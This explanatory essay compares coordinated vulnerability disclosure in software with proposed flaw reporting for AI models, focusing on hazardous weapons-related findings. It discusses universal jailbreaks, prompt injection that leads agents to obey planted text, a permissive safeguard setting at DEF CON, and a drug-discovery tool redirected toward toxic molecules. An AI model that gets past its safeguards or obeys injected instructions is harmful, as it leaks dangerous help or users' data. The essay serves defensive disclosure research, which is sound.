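# Coordinated disclosure of AI flaws and the handling of hazardous findings

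## How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works in software

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it, and publishing it only after it is fixed or an agreed deadline passes. Security researchers and software companies developed this practice during the 1990s and 2000s, mostly through disputes with each other. Researchers and AI companies now propose a similar process for flaws in AI systems, such as a method of bypassing the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping to build a weapon.

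If a finding shows that a model can give real help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, or with a serious cyberattack, a full report of it may contain that help and so be dangerous itself. Ordinary software bugs don't have this problem. How much of the software practice still applies to such findings depends on why it works for software.

### An ordinary case

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has handled reports of software vulnerabilities (security flaws) since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as gathering information from finders, coordinating how the people concerned share it, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedies to those people and the public.

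CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* lists five roles. The finder discovers the flaw and the reporter notifies the vendor. These are usually the same person, so "finder" covers both from here on. The vendor made or maintains the product. The deployer has to install the fix, and might be a hospital's IT department or a household. The coordinator is a third party who helps the others work together, though many cases don't have one.

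Suppose a researcher is testing her home router and finds that the small web server inside it lets anyone on the internet log in without a password. She checks that this happens every time, notes the software version and writes down the steps to reproduce it. She then sends all of this privately to the company that makes the web server, and the company acknowledges the report. Without that acknowledgment, she could not tell whether anyone had read the report or whether it made sense to keep waiting.

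The company's analysts then triage the report. They try to reproduce the flaw, since some reports are wrong, and rank it against everything else in their queue. A login bypass on an internet-facing device would go near the top. Engineers then write and test a patch, and the researcher tries it to confirm that the flaw is fixed. If the patch will take a while, the company may offer a workaround, such as switching off remote access.

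On an agreed day, the company publishes an advisory listing the affected products, what an attacker could do with the flaw, and where to get the fix. The advisory credits the researcher by name unless she prefers to stay anonymous, and she may also publish her own account. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret from her first report until the agreed day, a period called the embargo.

Router owners still have to install the patch. CERT/CC places the deployment phase after public awareness, so the public learns of the flaw while many machines still have it.

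### What the coordinator adds

The case above went smoothly because the researcher knew whom to write to and the vendor answered. The same web server may well be in routers from a dozen brands, and she owns only one of those routers.

CERT/CC was created after an emergency in which nobody knew whom to contact. On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a Cornell graduate student, began spreading through the networks that preceded today's internet. Researchers at Cornell noticed it at 5 pm, and by 9 pm it had reached a dozen more institutions, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. A warning sent from Harvard the next day took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, spent about three days checking other people's fixes and passing them on, then recommended a permanent team. The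 team was formed on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced it a month later, reasoning that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house because so many different systems were in use. The team's director, Richard Pethia, later reported that it had secure channels to about 800 software developers.

If the researcher had reported her router's flaw to CERT/CC, its staff would have analysed the report and decided whether to take it on. They turn down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff are short of time. After accepting a report, they contact the vendor and set a publication date, by default 45 days after the first contact attempt. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps develop and test the patch where necessary and looks for downstream vendors, which in this case are the router brands that built the web server into their products. Those brands can receive the patch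 privately before publication. If the vendor does not reply, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors, sends a reminder, and publishes anyway.

The vendor and the finder usually see a draft of the advisory one or two weeks before publication. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor that disputes the finding can have its own statement posted with the advisory. CERT/CC decides what appears on its site, but the finder still owns the information and may publish it at any time, so the embargo depends on the parties' agreement.

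An embargo can also include more people than "private report" suggests. CERT/CC gives advance information to parties it trusts who can contribute to a solution, including vendors whose products turn out not to have the flaw, outside experts, sponsors, and operators of critical infrastructure it believes is at risk. This is sensible for a router bug because more people can help, but it would make much less sense for a document that helps its readers make a weapon.

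### Identifiers and severity scores

By publication day the flaw normally has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a label made of a year and a number, so that vendors, database maintainers and system administrators can be sure they mean the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), vendors can often assign identifiers for their own products, and coordinators, research groups and companies that run bug bounties can assign them too. The rules define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. They advise against counting it as a vulnerability when someone only bypasses a detection technique that is inherently imperfect. For example, an email that gets past a spam filter would not normally get an identifier. This exclusion matters little in ordinary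 software, but AI developers rely on filters for much of their protection.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The current version has four groups of metrics. The base group covers the flaw itself, such as how hard it is to exploit and what an attacker gains. The threat group covers whether anyone is exploiting it. The environmental group adjusts for a particular organisation's circumstances, and the supplemental group holds extra context. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, states that CVSS does not measure risk. For example, a flaw that scores 9.8 poses no danger if nobody runs the affected program.

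### Secrecy, publication and the deadline

In the early years, people who found a flaw told the vendor privately and did nothing more. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2001) recounted in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that even after 1988, CERT verified reports and alerted vendors but published only once a fix existed. A vendor that never fixed a flaw therefore never faced publication. Some flaws stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to discuss them publicly.

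The reaction was full disclosure, which meant publishing the details for everyone at once. Its main venue was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. Jeremy Rauch (1999) made the case for it in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, though he was not neutral, as a founder of the site that ran Bugtraq. He argued that the quiet approach assumes the honest finder got there first, when attackers may have had the flaw for months or years. He added that exploits (working attack code) had repeatedly surfaced between the private report and the patch. Both points are important because secrecy protects people only if attackers don't already know about the flaw. Rauch also noted that many Bugtraq posters told the vendor before they posted, so the two camps differed less in practice than in their rhetoric.

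Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, argued against publishing instructions for exploiting flaws in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He pointed to five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that all used flaws for which someone had published step-by-step instructions. In places, the worms reused the published code and even its file names. In his view, administrators gained nothing from these instructions because they could install a patch without knowing how the attack worked. He also argued that publication had not scared users into protecting themselves, since few had installed the patches, which had been available for as much as a year before some of the worms.

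This is decent evidence against publishing attack code. It is a much weaker argument for keeping the flaws themselves secret, and Culp did not really use it that way. He endorsed telling the vendor privately, waiting for the patch, and then publishing which products had the flaw and what damage it allowed.

Schneier proposed comparing secrecy and full disclosure by plotting the danger from a flaw against time and looking at the area under the curve, which he called the window of exposure. The danger rises when someone discovers the flaw, as word spreads, and when the flaw is announced. It jumps by orders of magnitude once someone writes a tool that unskilled people can use. It falls after the patch, but never to zero. Advocates of secrecy try to keep the danger low, while advocates of full disclosure accept a higher peak so that the danger falls sooner.

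A deadline goes some way toward both. From 9 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) committed to publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a patch existed. This gives the vendor time to fix the flaw but prevents it from keeping the report secret by doing nothing. CERT/CC thought a shorter period would be unrealistic for a large organisation. It also thought that if nobody handled publication responsibly, frustrated finders would publish on their own to make the vendor act. It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing an established standard. CERT/CC declined to distribute exploits because, in its experience, they benefit few people compared with the number they harm.

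Coordinated disclosure relies on the threat of publication to make vendors act. Flaws mostly harm users rather than vendors, so vendors tend to treat them as a public-relations problem. In *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007), Schneier concluded that giving vendors a head start was a good idea only as long as full publication remained the alternative.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT and SecurityFocus to estimate that disclosure raised the chance of a vendor releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. Vendors were also slower to patch flaws that CERT had not disclosed. These estimates come from past cases, not an experiment, but they agree with what CERT/CC and Schneier reported from practice.

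A later study by Kenna Security, a security company, and the Cyentia Institute analysed 473 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, the study found that releasing exploit code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry. This does not contradict the earlier result, because publishing a flaw is different from publishing a ready-made attack. The sample also includes only exploited flaws, so it cannot show how often early publication led to a quick repair without an attack. The combined evidence favours publishing flaws on a deadline and withholding the exploit code, which is roughly what CERT/CC chose in 2000.

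### Four assumptions

The practice works when certain things are true of the flaw. Software people rarely spell them out, because in software they mostly hold.

1. **The flaw has an identifiable vendor.** Somebody must be able to receive the report and change the product. Shared components already strain this assumption, which is why CERT/CC spends effort on downstream vendors.

2. **A fix exists.** Schneier described a vulnerability as a programming mistake, and engineers can usually correct a mistake and test the correction. Where they cannot do so easily, the case for publishing weakens: Schneier, for all his enthusiasm for disclosure, opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control.

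3. **The fix ends most of the danger.** A patched router is safe from that attack even if every criminal has read the advisory. Culp's worms show the limit, since a patch protects only the machines that have it. Still, each owner has a remedy to hand.

4. **Publication helps defenders more than attackers.** Administrators can check their own systems, and other programmers can learn to avoid the same mistake. Rauch's example was the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data than it has set aside room for. He recalled ten new exploits of this type a week, falling to a trickle once programmers had discussed the problem in the open. (He gave no data for this.) CERT/CC expects to publish *sooner* when a threat is especially serious, which makes sense only if readers can use the information to protect themselves.

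The fourth assumption seems the least likely to hold for a hazardous finding, meaning one whose content would help someone cause mass harm. Someone who learns that a router is open to attack can unplug it, but a member of the public who learns how to make a weapon can take no comparable step.

### The AI terms

A general-purpose AI model is a system that a developer trains on a very large body of text and other data to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on almost any subject. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which the training process sets. Because programmers don't write the weights by hand, an unwanted behaviour seldom has a faulty line of code that someone can find and correct. The developer is the counterpart of the software vendor.

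Many developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface. Unlike the router maker, they can change the service for everybody at once, without waiting for users to install anything. Other developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. The developer cannot recall those copies or force an update on them.

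A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. The developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, or add a classifier, a separate filter that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

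Results like that are a large part of why outsiders test models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that developers cannfind every critical flaw themselves, particularly when people use a system in settings that nobody considered during development. External testers bring specialist knowledge and methods that the developer's staff may lack, and they are independent of the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a body like CERT/CC to receive these testers' findings, largely because no vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely under CERT/CC's system. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

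## What counts as an AI flaw, and how a hazardous finding differs

An AI equivalent of CERT/CC would first have to decide which reports to accept. This is fairly easy for software, because the CVE rules define a vulnerability by its damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. A chatbot that invents a court case doesn't obviously damage any of these, and neither does one that correctly explains how to make something dangerous. Early AI problems rarely entered the system for tracking software vulnerabilities. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) counted only one entry about a weakness in a machine-learning model in the US National Vulnerability Database as of September 2022. That entry described a way to get past an email spam filter.

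### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

Reporting forms for AI differ in what they accept and in the words they use for it. Longpre and colleagues define four terms:

- A flaw is a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy, where the policy concerns safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the AI system.
- An incident is a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation.
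- A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use this word.
- A vulnerability is also a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, but security professionals use the word, and they use it for threats to software.

Flaw is the broadest term. A flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been harmed. A hazard is different from a hazardous finding. A biased hiring tool is a hazard because it may harm applicants, but a report about it is not a hazardous finding, since it would not help anyone cause mass harm.

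Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw closely resembles CERT/CC's earlier definition of a software vulnerability, which is quoted in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). Both cover violations of an explicit or implicit policy, but CERT/CC means a security policy, while Longpre and colleagues include safety and other unwanted effects.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argues that many serious reports about AI, especially those about bias, do not fit the CVE definition. It proposes the word "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside a model's defined intent and scope. The intent is the developer's statement of what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope sets the limits, including known problems that the developer cannot or will not fix soon. The developer would publish both in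 a model card, a document that accompanies the model.

Under the proposal, a finder submits sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have given, and argues that these conflict with the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour falls within scope and violates the intent. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may see the developer's confidential data. Once a report is accepted, the system keeps the samples and retests later versions of the model, because a problem that disappears in one version can return in the next. Keeping the samples is sensible for most flaws, but for weapons-related ones it would build up an archive of dangerous questions and answers.

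The two definitions of a flaw give different results for a model whose developer promises nothing. One of Cattell and colleagues' sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections and excludes a class of attacks for that reason. If such a model helped someone with a weapon, it might have no flaw by their definition, since the developer never ruled this out in the model card. Longpre and colleagues' definition would still apply, because it allows for implicit policies. Their definition seems better for hazardous findings, because a developer should not be able to stop a problem from counting as a flaw by writing less documentation.

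Cattell and colleagues let their panel consider common uses that the card omits and decide that an out-of-scope problem deserves public disclosure because of its potential impact. Although a large potential impact is a good reason to publicize a model's bias, it is the main reason to keep a weapons-related finding private.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that showed how much the proposal depends on the model's card. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants filed 200 reports on OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented, and a reader could take the card to support that use. The developer's panel responded by changing the card to exclude legal advice, which warned careful users but did not change the model's answers. A similar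 warning about weapons would do very little to prevent misuse, because people who wanted to build weapons would ignore it.

### What is new about AI flaws

One wrong answer from an AI model usually isn't enough to show a flaw, because the model's answers vary and people expect some of them to be wrong. A login bypass on a router, by contrast, either works or it doesn't. Cattell and colleagues use a spam filter as an example. A report that it missed one email is of little use, but a report of an easy, repeatable way around it is valuable. At DEF CON, the panel most often rejected reports because they gave an example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic.

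McGregor and colleagues describe two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. Both incidents caused real harm, but they can't show on their own whether the chatbots were making errors at their usual rate or had some deeper problem. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that a report about a model's outputs state how often relevant prompts produce the bad output.

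The standard of proof has to change when the output could help someone cause mass harm. Cattell and colleagues allow for failures so serious that a single one is too many, and help with a weapon surely belongs among them. Suppose a jailbreak produces a dangerous answer in only 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 attempts. An error rate of 1% might be excellent for a spam filter, but it would not stop a patient attacker unless the developer noticed the attempts and closed the account. (If some of the answers are wrong, the attacker also has to recognise the right one, which may be hard for a novice.)

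Unwritten policies also make it harder to agree on what counts as a flaw. Many people would agree that a chatbot should not help with a poisoning, even if its developer never wrote this down. They would agree less about whether it should explain how a poison works, since the question could come from a nurse or a murderer. The DEF CON panel repeatedly encountered outputs whose harmfulness depended on the user's intent, and refusing would have been wrong for a user with a good reason to ask. By contrast, a router login that can be bypassed is flawed whatever the intent of the person bypassing it.

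Longpre and Appel write that certain kinds of flaws often transfer from one general-purpose AI system to another. Software has a rough equivalent. Spring and colleagues explain that a weakness in a shared protocol or algorithm affects every product that uses it, as happened with DES, an old encryption method. If nobody can use a protocol securely, the protocol itself gets one identifier under the CVE rules, which makes clear that its designers must repair it. Language models have no common designer to notify because each developer trains its own model, so a finder who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed.

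### Three things that one report can contain

Suppose a finder gets a closed chatbot to give a detailed, correct answer to a question about biological weapons. She writes down what she did and attaches the conversation. Her report documents a failed safeguard and a dangerous capability, and it includes a conversation that is itself dangerous to read. These three problems need separate treatment, and only the failed safeguard resembles a software bug.

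The safeguard's developer meant it to work and can reproduce the failure, adjust the classifier or the refusal training, and test the result. Sometimes the cause is an ordinary configuration mistake. At DEF CON, a filter called WildGuard was supposed to block harmful requests to OLMo. While processing reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that the event's integration of WildGuard used a more permissive setting than they expected, which made jailbreaks easier. An engineer can correct a mistake like that much as they would fix a faulty login page.

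AI flaws are often mitigated rather than fixed, in the software sense of those terms. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the code in place, as filtering network traffic does. A classifier that blocks questions about weapons is similar to a mitigation, since the model behind it could still answer them.

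That remaining ability is the capability. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the question of what the equivalent of patching would be for AI systems, and for capabilities there is still no good answer. Cattell and colleagues list retraining the model, modifying its architecture and redefining its purpose as possible remedies for problems in machine learning. Redefining the purpose leaves the capability in place, and retraining the model or modifying its architecture is very different from applying a patch.

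The evidence in a hazardous finding is dangerous because a reader may no longer need the model. Correct instructions for a weapon still work after the developer has blocked the question that produced them, whereas attack code for a router is useless against a router that has the patch. Cyber findings fall somewhere between the two. If a model writes a working attack on a widely used program, the attack loses most of its value once the program's vendor releases a patch and people install it.

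Hazardous findings raise a version of what philosophers of science call the dual-use problem. *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* describes it as a choice about whether to pursue work that is likely to create or spread knowledge that someone might misuse. It gives the example of physicists who were ambivalent about joining the Manhattan Project. A finder who tests a model for weapons knowledge faces the same choice on a smaller scale, because her proof that a safeguard failed may be a new copy of the information it was meant to withhold.

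The closest parallel to a hazardous finding in existing AI reporting is child sexual abuse material. Longpre and colleagues point out that merely possessing or submitting evidence of it may be illegal, so their form includes a question about it at the start and sends the finder elsewhere. None of the opening questions is about weapons.

A safeguard failure and a hazardous finding do not always occur together. A safeguard may let through an answer that is wrong or that anyone could find in a textbook, which is a flaw but poses little danger. A developer's staff may discover a dangerous capability by testing a version of the model without safeguards, in which case no safeguard has failed. An outside finder often cannot tell whether an answer is dangerous, because judging it requires expert knowledge. Consulting an expert means sharing a possibly dangerous answer with another person. The DEF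 CON panel had to decide whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance, and its members relied on whatever tools and outside training they had.

### Is a dangerous capability a flaw?

There is a reasonable case that a model's hazardous knowledge of biology isn't a flaw. The developer meant the model to know biology and made no programming mistake, so there is nothing to correct in the way Schneier had in mind. Much of the knowledge that would help with a weapon also helps doctors and vaccine researchers, and an engineer cannot simply delete it from the weights. The developer could train a new model without the dangerous material, but would probably lose some useful biology too, and could not be certain that the new model wouldn't work out what was missing.

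Counting capabilities as flaws could also make the word "flaw" useless for sorting reports. Models are improving at science in general, and nearly every improvement brings some potential for misuse. A coordinator could do little with a report that a new model is better at chemistry.

Cattell and colleagues want the card to cover the entire system because people use whole systems, including whatever stands between the user and the model. In one of their examples, a language model's card states that it can produce hate speech, while the system's card states that a separate detector blocks it. Hate speech that reaches a user is then a flaw in the system, even though the model did what its card described. Similarly, a developer who releases a model with dangerous knowledge and no adequate safeguard has made a decision that lets users violate a policy almost everyone would accept. CERT/CC's definition,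 as Spring and colleagues quote it, already lists design decisions among the causes of vulnerabilities.

The reply seems stronger, mainly because it identifies someone who can act, but it depends heavily on what "adequate" means. A model that repeats information found in any library needs less protection than one that makes an attacker much more capable, and it is difficult to measure how much more capable a model makes an attacker.

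The finder faces a practical problem whether or not a capability counts as a flaw. If it doesn't, she may have nowhere to report it. Longpre and Appel note that developers' bug bounties often cover only security flaws. If the capability does count as a flaw, her report may enter a process meant to lead to a fix and then publication.

### Five cases

The table applies these distinctions to five cases. The answers are judgements, and details could change some of them.

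| Case | Who can fix it? | Does it transfer? | Is the evidence dangerous? | Does a fix end the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool ranks one group lower | The tool's developer | Possibly, to tools with similar training data | No, though it may contain personal data | Mostly, for future applicants |
| Text on a web page hijacks an agent | The agent's builder and the model's developer | Often | Yes, until the fix | Largely, if the builder also limits what the agent can do |
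| A closed model's safeguard fails on a biological question | The developer, for all users at once | Often | Yes, and it stays dangerous if the answer is correct | Only for that jailbreak on that model |
| An open-weight model has the same knowledge | Nobody, for copies that people already have | Yes, to models built from it | Yes, and it stays dangerous | No |
| A drug-discovery model proposes toxic molecules | Each owner, for its own tool | Yes, to similar tools | Yes, if the predictions are right | No |

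The hiring tool shows why AI needed a wider word than "vulnerability", since its flaw involves no attacker and no data leak. The evidence has to be statistical, because one rejection can't show whether the ranking is biased. Cattell and colleagues add that even a good hiring model may slightly miss an exact demographic split. If the card allows for no error, this violates it on a strict reading, but their panel might not recognise a report when the error is within industry standards. Outsiders can gather this kind of evidence, and Longpre and colleagues cite an external audit of LinkedIn's Talent Search for gender and racial bias. Publishing the flaw helps because employers can stop using the tool and applicants can complain. If employers have already turned people down because of the ranking, there is an incident as well as a flaw, and repairing the model won't undo those rejections.

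An agent is an AI system that takes actions for its user, such as browsing the web or answering email. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in text that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This is the closest of the five cases to a software vulnerability because it involves an attacker, who may steal private information. How much it matters depends on the product. Cattell and colleagues write that a basic chatbot may not be vulnerable, whereas a system with access to email or a calendar needs protection. They also cite Microsoft's bounty programme, which excluded prompt injections unless they reached other users' privileged information. The agent's builder can remove access that the agent doesn't need, even if the model's developer never makes the model fully resistant. Coordinated disclosure fits this case fairly well if the finder tells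 the builder, the developer and anyone else whose agents have the same weakness.

The developer of the closed model can block the jailbreak for every user at once, but the knowledge is still in the model. The research that Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite suggests that other jailbreaks may be easy to find. If the method also works on other developers' models, publishing it after one developer's repair could expose those models. The finder could eventually publish that the safeguard failed and that the developer repaired it, but a correct answer about a biological weapon remains unsafe to publish however much time passes.

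The open-weight model may contain the same knowledge, but a classifier on the developer's servers does not protect a copy on someone else's computer. The developer can withdraw the download and change the next release, and websites that host the model can remove it, but none of this affects existing copies. People may also have made new models by fine-tuning it (training it further), which Longpre and colleagues name as one way that flaws spread. Even a short public statement that the model is good at a particular dangerous task could help an attacker choose it. A 45-day deadline would pressure a developer who cannot fix the copies already in circulation.

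The drug-discovery case is real. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was invited in 2020 to speak at a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* observes that an invitation to this conference often prompts speakers to start considering how others might misuse their work. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, two of the company's scientists, took software that normally avoids toxic molecules and had it look for them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

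The two men were uncomfortable with the result and stopped. They did not narrow the list by computer or test any of the substances. Urbina and colleagues published a commentary on the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, left out operational detail, and briefed the White House science office. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist, told Scientific American that he agreed with their decision. Once they could show that the threat was possible, he said, they were obliged not to push it further.

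No safeguard had failed, because the software did what its owners asked. The company had both developed the tool and found the problem, so it could restrict access to the tool. But the finding applied to a whole class of tools, and no vendor was responsible for all of them. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, explains that the methods that design useful molecules work equally well whether the goal is to avoid predicted toxicity or to increase it, which makes a patch hard to imagine.

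According to the same review, the experiment showed that someone could easily redirect such a tool, but not that any of the proposed molecules was toxic, since nobody made or tested them. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that theoretical possibilities had repeatedly proved unworkable in past weapons programmes, and she thought regulation might be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that such software could still speed up the making of lethal weapons. An experiment could help to settle their disagreement, but it would involve making candidate chemical weapons, so acting responsibly meant leaving the severity of the finding uncertain. A software vendor, by contrast, can reproduce a reported bug to see how bad it is.

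The commentary recommended offering access to such models through a controlled interface, with code and data available on request. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the commentary also called for a hotline to the authorities, to take reports of lapses and of people developing toxic molecules for non-therapeutic purposes. The hotline might not have suited the company's own finding, which reached others through a conference talk, a journal and a government briefing.

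## What a flaw report contains, and what it should leave out

Finders often have no standard form for reporting an AI flaw. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes two common outcomes, in which the finder either emails the developer and nobody sees the report again, or posts the flaw on social media to shame the developer. Neither guarantees that the flaw gets fixed. Several groups have proposed standard forms, mostly to give developers enough detail to reproduce a flaw. If a report of a hazardous finding leaked, the same detail could help an attacker.

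### The 2025 template

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, March 2025) proposed a standard AI flaw report based on practice in software security. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, the finder identifies the system, gives the relevant times, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policies it violates, and adds tags that help the developer decide what to fix first. Some fields fill in automatically on submission, and others are optional.

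The system field should record more than the model's name. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that one model can reach users in many ways. Anthropic's Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. A fix may depend on all of these details, and on the user's location, because local laws differ. Longpre and colleagues later surveyed existing forms and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

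The times matter because a developer can change a hosted model without its users noticing. If someone checks the report and can't reproduce the flaw, the times help show whether the finder made a mistake or the developer has since changed the model.

The description and the steps to reproduce the flaw serve the same purpose as in the router case. They also help a recipient recognise the flaw in another developer's model.

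The report has a policy field because a flaw is defined as something that allows a policy violation. When Longpre and colleagues tried out a later form, they heard that the label "policy violations" sounded as if the reporter was admitting to one, so they changed it to "potential policy violations". Finders have some reason to worry about this, since a developer's terms of service may forbid the testing that uncovered the flaw.

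For flaws in a model's outputs, the template adds a failure rate. A finder could easily distort this rate by running a prompt a thousand times and sending in only the ten failures. The organisers of the DEF CON event prevented this by recording every prompt and output. Even so, McGregor and colleagues found in spot checks that the arguments in several reports did not match the data. They thought the most useful addition to their software would be a way for finders to label each output themselves, for example as safe or unsafe.

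### What existing forms collect

The template's designers noted that the information a report needs depends on the case, for example on whether the flaw has already caused harm. Some of them later built FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting AI flaws, and released a demo in mid-2026. To prepare, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, coordinators and security researchers. They found five recurring problems.

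Reporting channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know about the channels that OpenAI and Anthropic offer, and even fewer knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Outside the largest companies, there may be no channel. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

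It is also unclear which flaws each channel accepts. Google, for example, defines four categories of prompt attack, but its reward programme covers only three. The channels classify harms differently, so a report written for one may not fit another.

Flaw report forms vary widely in how much information they request. A form that OpenAI runs through the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd has 7 fields, while one from MITRE, a US non-profit that tracks attacks on AI systems, has 53. Reporters wanted short forms and recipients wanted long ones. Recipients also wanted to know whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, because this affects how quickly they must act, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included this question.

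The fourth problem is that organisations rarely pass on the reports they receive. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for coordinating with other organisations, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Nine of the systems have a route to public disclosure, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous.

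Most systems offer little guidance on material that is illegal to possess regardless of intent. The main example is child sexual abuse material. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on it within its own reporting process, although Google's programme sends researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw and incident and sorts them with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. The first two answers determine whether the finder fills in a report for a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Questions about attackers appear only if an attack is plausible, so someone reporting a biased hiring tool doesn't have to answer them.

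The form has eight steps and up to 30 fields, six of them required: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the classification of the flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier need not reveal the reporter's name. The steps to reproduce the flaw, the statistics and the evidence files are also optional. Longpre and colleagues made them optional to keep the form short, but a reporter with dangerous evidence can also leave it out and still submit a valid report.

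The output is a file that both people and software can read. One version uses JSON, a text format that labels each piece of information. The other uses JSON-LD, which adds links between the pieces, such as from a model to its developer and version. A recipient's software can then sort the report or convert it to the recipient's database format. The JSON-LD file also contains a complete copy of the original report, for recipients whose software cannot follow the links. Anyone redacting the file would also have to redact that copy.

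The finder can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list where likely ones are already selected. One possible destination is VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to handle software vulnerabilities, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that only a few organisations received reports directly at the demo stage.

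There is not yet evidence that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination to future research. They asked security researchers to use early versions to report real flaws they had already found, which exposed problems such as confusing terms and missing "unknown" options. These trials are useful for designing a form, but they can't show whether it would make other people more willing to report, because the participants had already agreed to file reports. A 53-field form probably puts some people off, but the survey did not measure how many give up. Most of the organisations consulted were North American or European.

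### When the evidence is dangerous

The expected harm from a leak is roughly the chance of a leak multiplied by the harm it would do. More detail in a report increases the harm, and more recipients increase the chance. Zhu and colleagues write that a finder might ideally report a transferable flaw to a dozen or more organisations. If each of 12 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. That may be acceptable for a report about a biased hiring tool, which the finder probably wants to publish anyway, but it is high for a report that contains a correct answer about a biological weapon.

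Removing details also makes a report harder to check, and developers need to check reports because some finders exaggerate or misjudge what they have seen. If a finder reports only that a model "helped with a weapon", an overworked triage team could reasonably put the report aside.

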